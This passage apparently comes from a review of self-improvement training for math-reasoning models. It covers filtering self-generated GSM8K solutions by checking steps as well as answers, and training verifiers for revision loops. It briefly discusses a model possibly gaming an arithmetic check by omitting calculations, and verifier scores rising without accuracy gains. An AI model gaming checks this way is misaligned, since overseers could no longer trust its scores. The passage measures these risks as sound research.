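A solution can reach the right number through two errors that cancel out. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether removing such solutions helps. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions to each GSM8K problem. The strictest filter required a correct final answer, then recomputed the arithmetic with algebra software and checked for contradictory or impossible values.

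| Filter | Accepted in round 1 | GSM8K after round 5 | MATH-500 after round 5 | Self-BLEU, round 1 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one random solution per problem) | – | 73.2% | 41.4% | 0.32 → 0.64 |
| Correct final answer | 78% | 85.8% | 46.2% | 0.31 → 0.41 |
| Majority vote | 80% | 85.1% | 48.0% | 0.31 → 0.40 |
| Answer and steps | 52% | 91.0% | 51.2% | 0.30 → 0.35 |

The model started at 80.5% on GSM8K and 45.5% on MATH-500, a set of harder problems that it never trained on. With no filter, accuracy fell on both tests and variety fell sharply. This fits the earlier account of temperature, because every round sampled at 0.7 and continued from the previous round's model. The unfiltered model trained on far fewer solutions than the others, so filtering may not be the only cause of the difference.

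The majority vote did about as well as the answer key. GSM8K is an easy case for voting, though, because the model already got most of the problems right.

The unfiltered run is also a useful control. It gained 1.6 points in the first round, compared with 3.7 for the strictest filter, so a large part of the strictest filter's first gain may not depend on filtering. The 1.6-point gain may also be noise, since repeated evaluations of the same model varied by one or two points. The strictest filter's lead after five rounds is too large to be noise, but it comes from one model on one kind of problem.

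The arithmetic check automatically passed any solution with no recognisable calculations, so the model could have learned to pass by leaving such calculations out. Instead, the share of correct solutions with at least one recognisable calculation rose from 78% to 88%.

The extra checks took only about ten minutes of computing per round, but the method needs known correct answers, more samples, and rules written for each subject. The model's outputs still became less varied, though more slowly, and Self-BLEU doesn't measure whether the model lost rare solutions. Memorisation is still possible, although the gain on MATH-500 suggests it wasn't the main effect.

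### Training the model to find its own errors

Wu and Raghunathan tried to improve the self-judge. They studied loops of up to 20 rounds in which a model writes a solution, a verifier criticises it, and the model revises it. When the verifier was untrained, its scores rose from round to round while accuracy stalled, which is over-optimisation without any change to the weights.

One method trains a verifier by using the fact that a model finds errors more easily when it can compare a solution with a correct one. One copy of the model sees the reference solution and writes feedback. A second copy, which doesn't see it, learns to give the same feedback and to judge whether the answer is right. On mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than a fifth of the time, revision with the trained verifier reached 27.4% accuracy, compared with 20.6% with the untrained one. At the same acceptance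 rate, the trained verifier's precision was three to five times as high.

When the solver was then trained with the verifier's feedback, using an answer key for the reward, its first attempts without feedback improved from 36.7% to 47.7% on the same kind of problem. Further ordinary reinforcement learning produced no gain. Feedback from the untrained solver itself worked nearly as well for first attempts, but less well after 20 revisions.

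Pass@k generally improved over the first ten rounds of revision, but at larger k it eventually peaked and then declined, and this happened later for harder problems than for easier ones. The study included only one round of training the solver this way, so it can't show how many training rounds would be useful.

The method requires a set of reference solutions, a trained verifier and many extra model calls for each problem. It makes over-optimisation less likely but does not specifically address memorisation, and too many revisions can still make the answers less varied.
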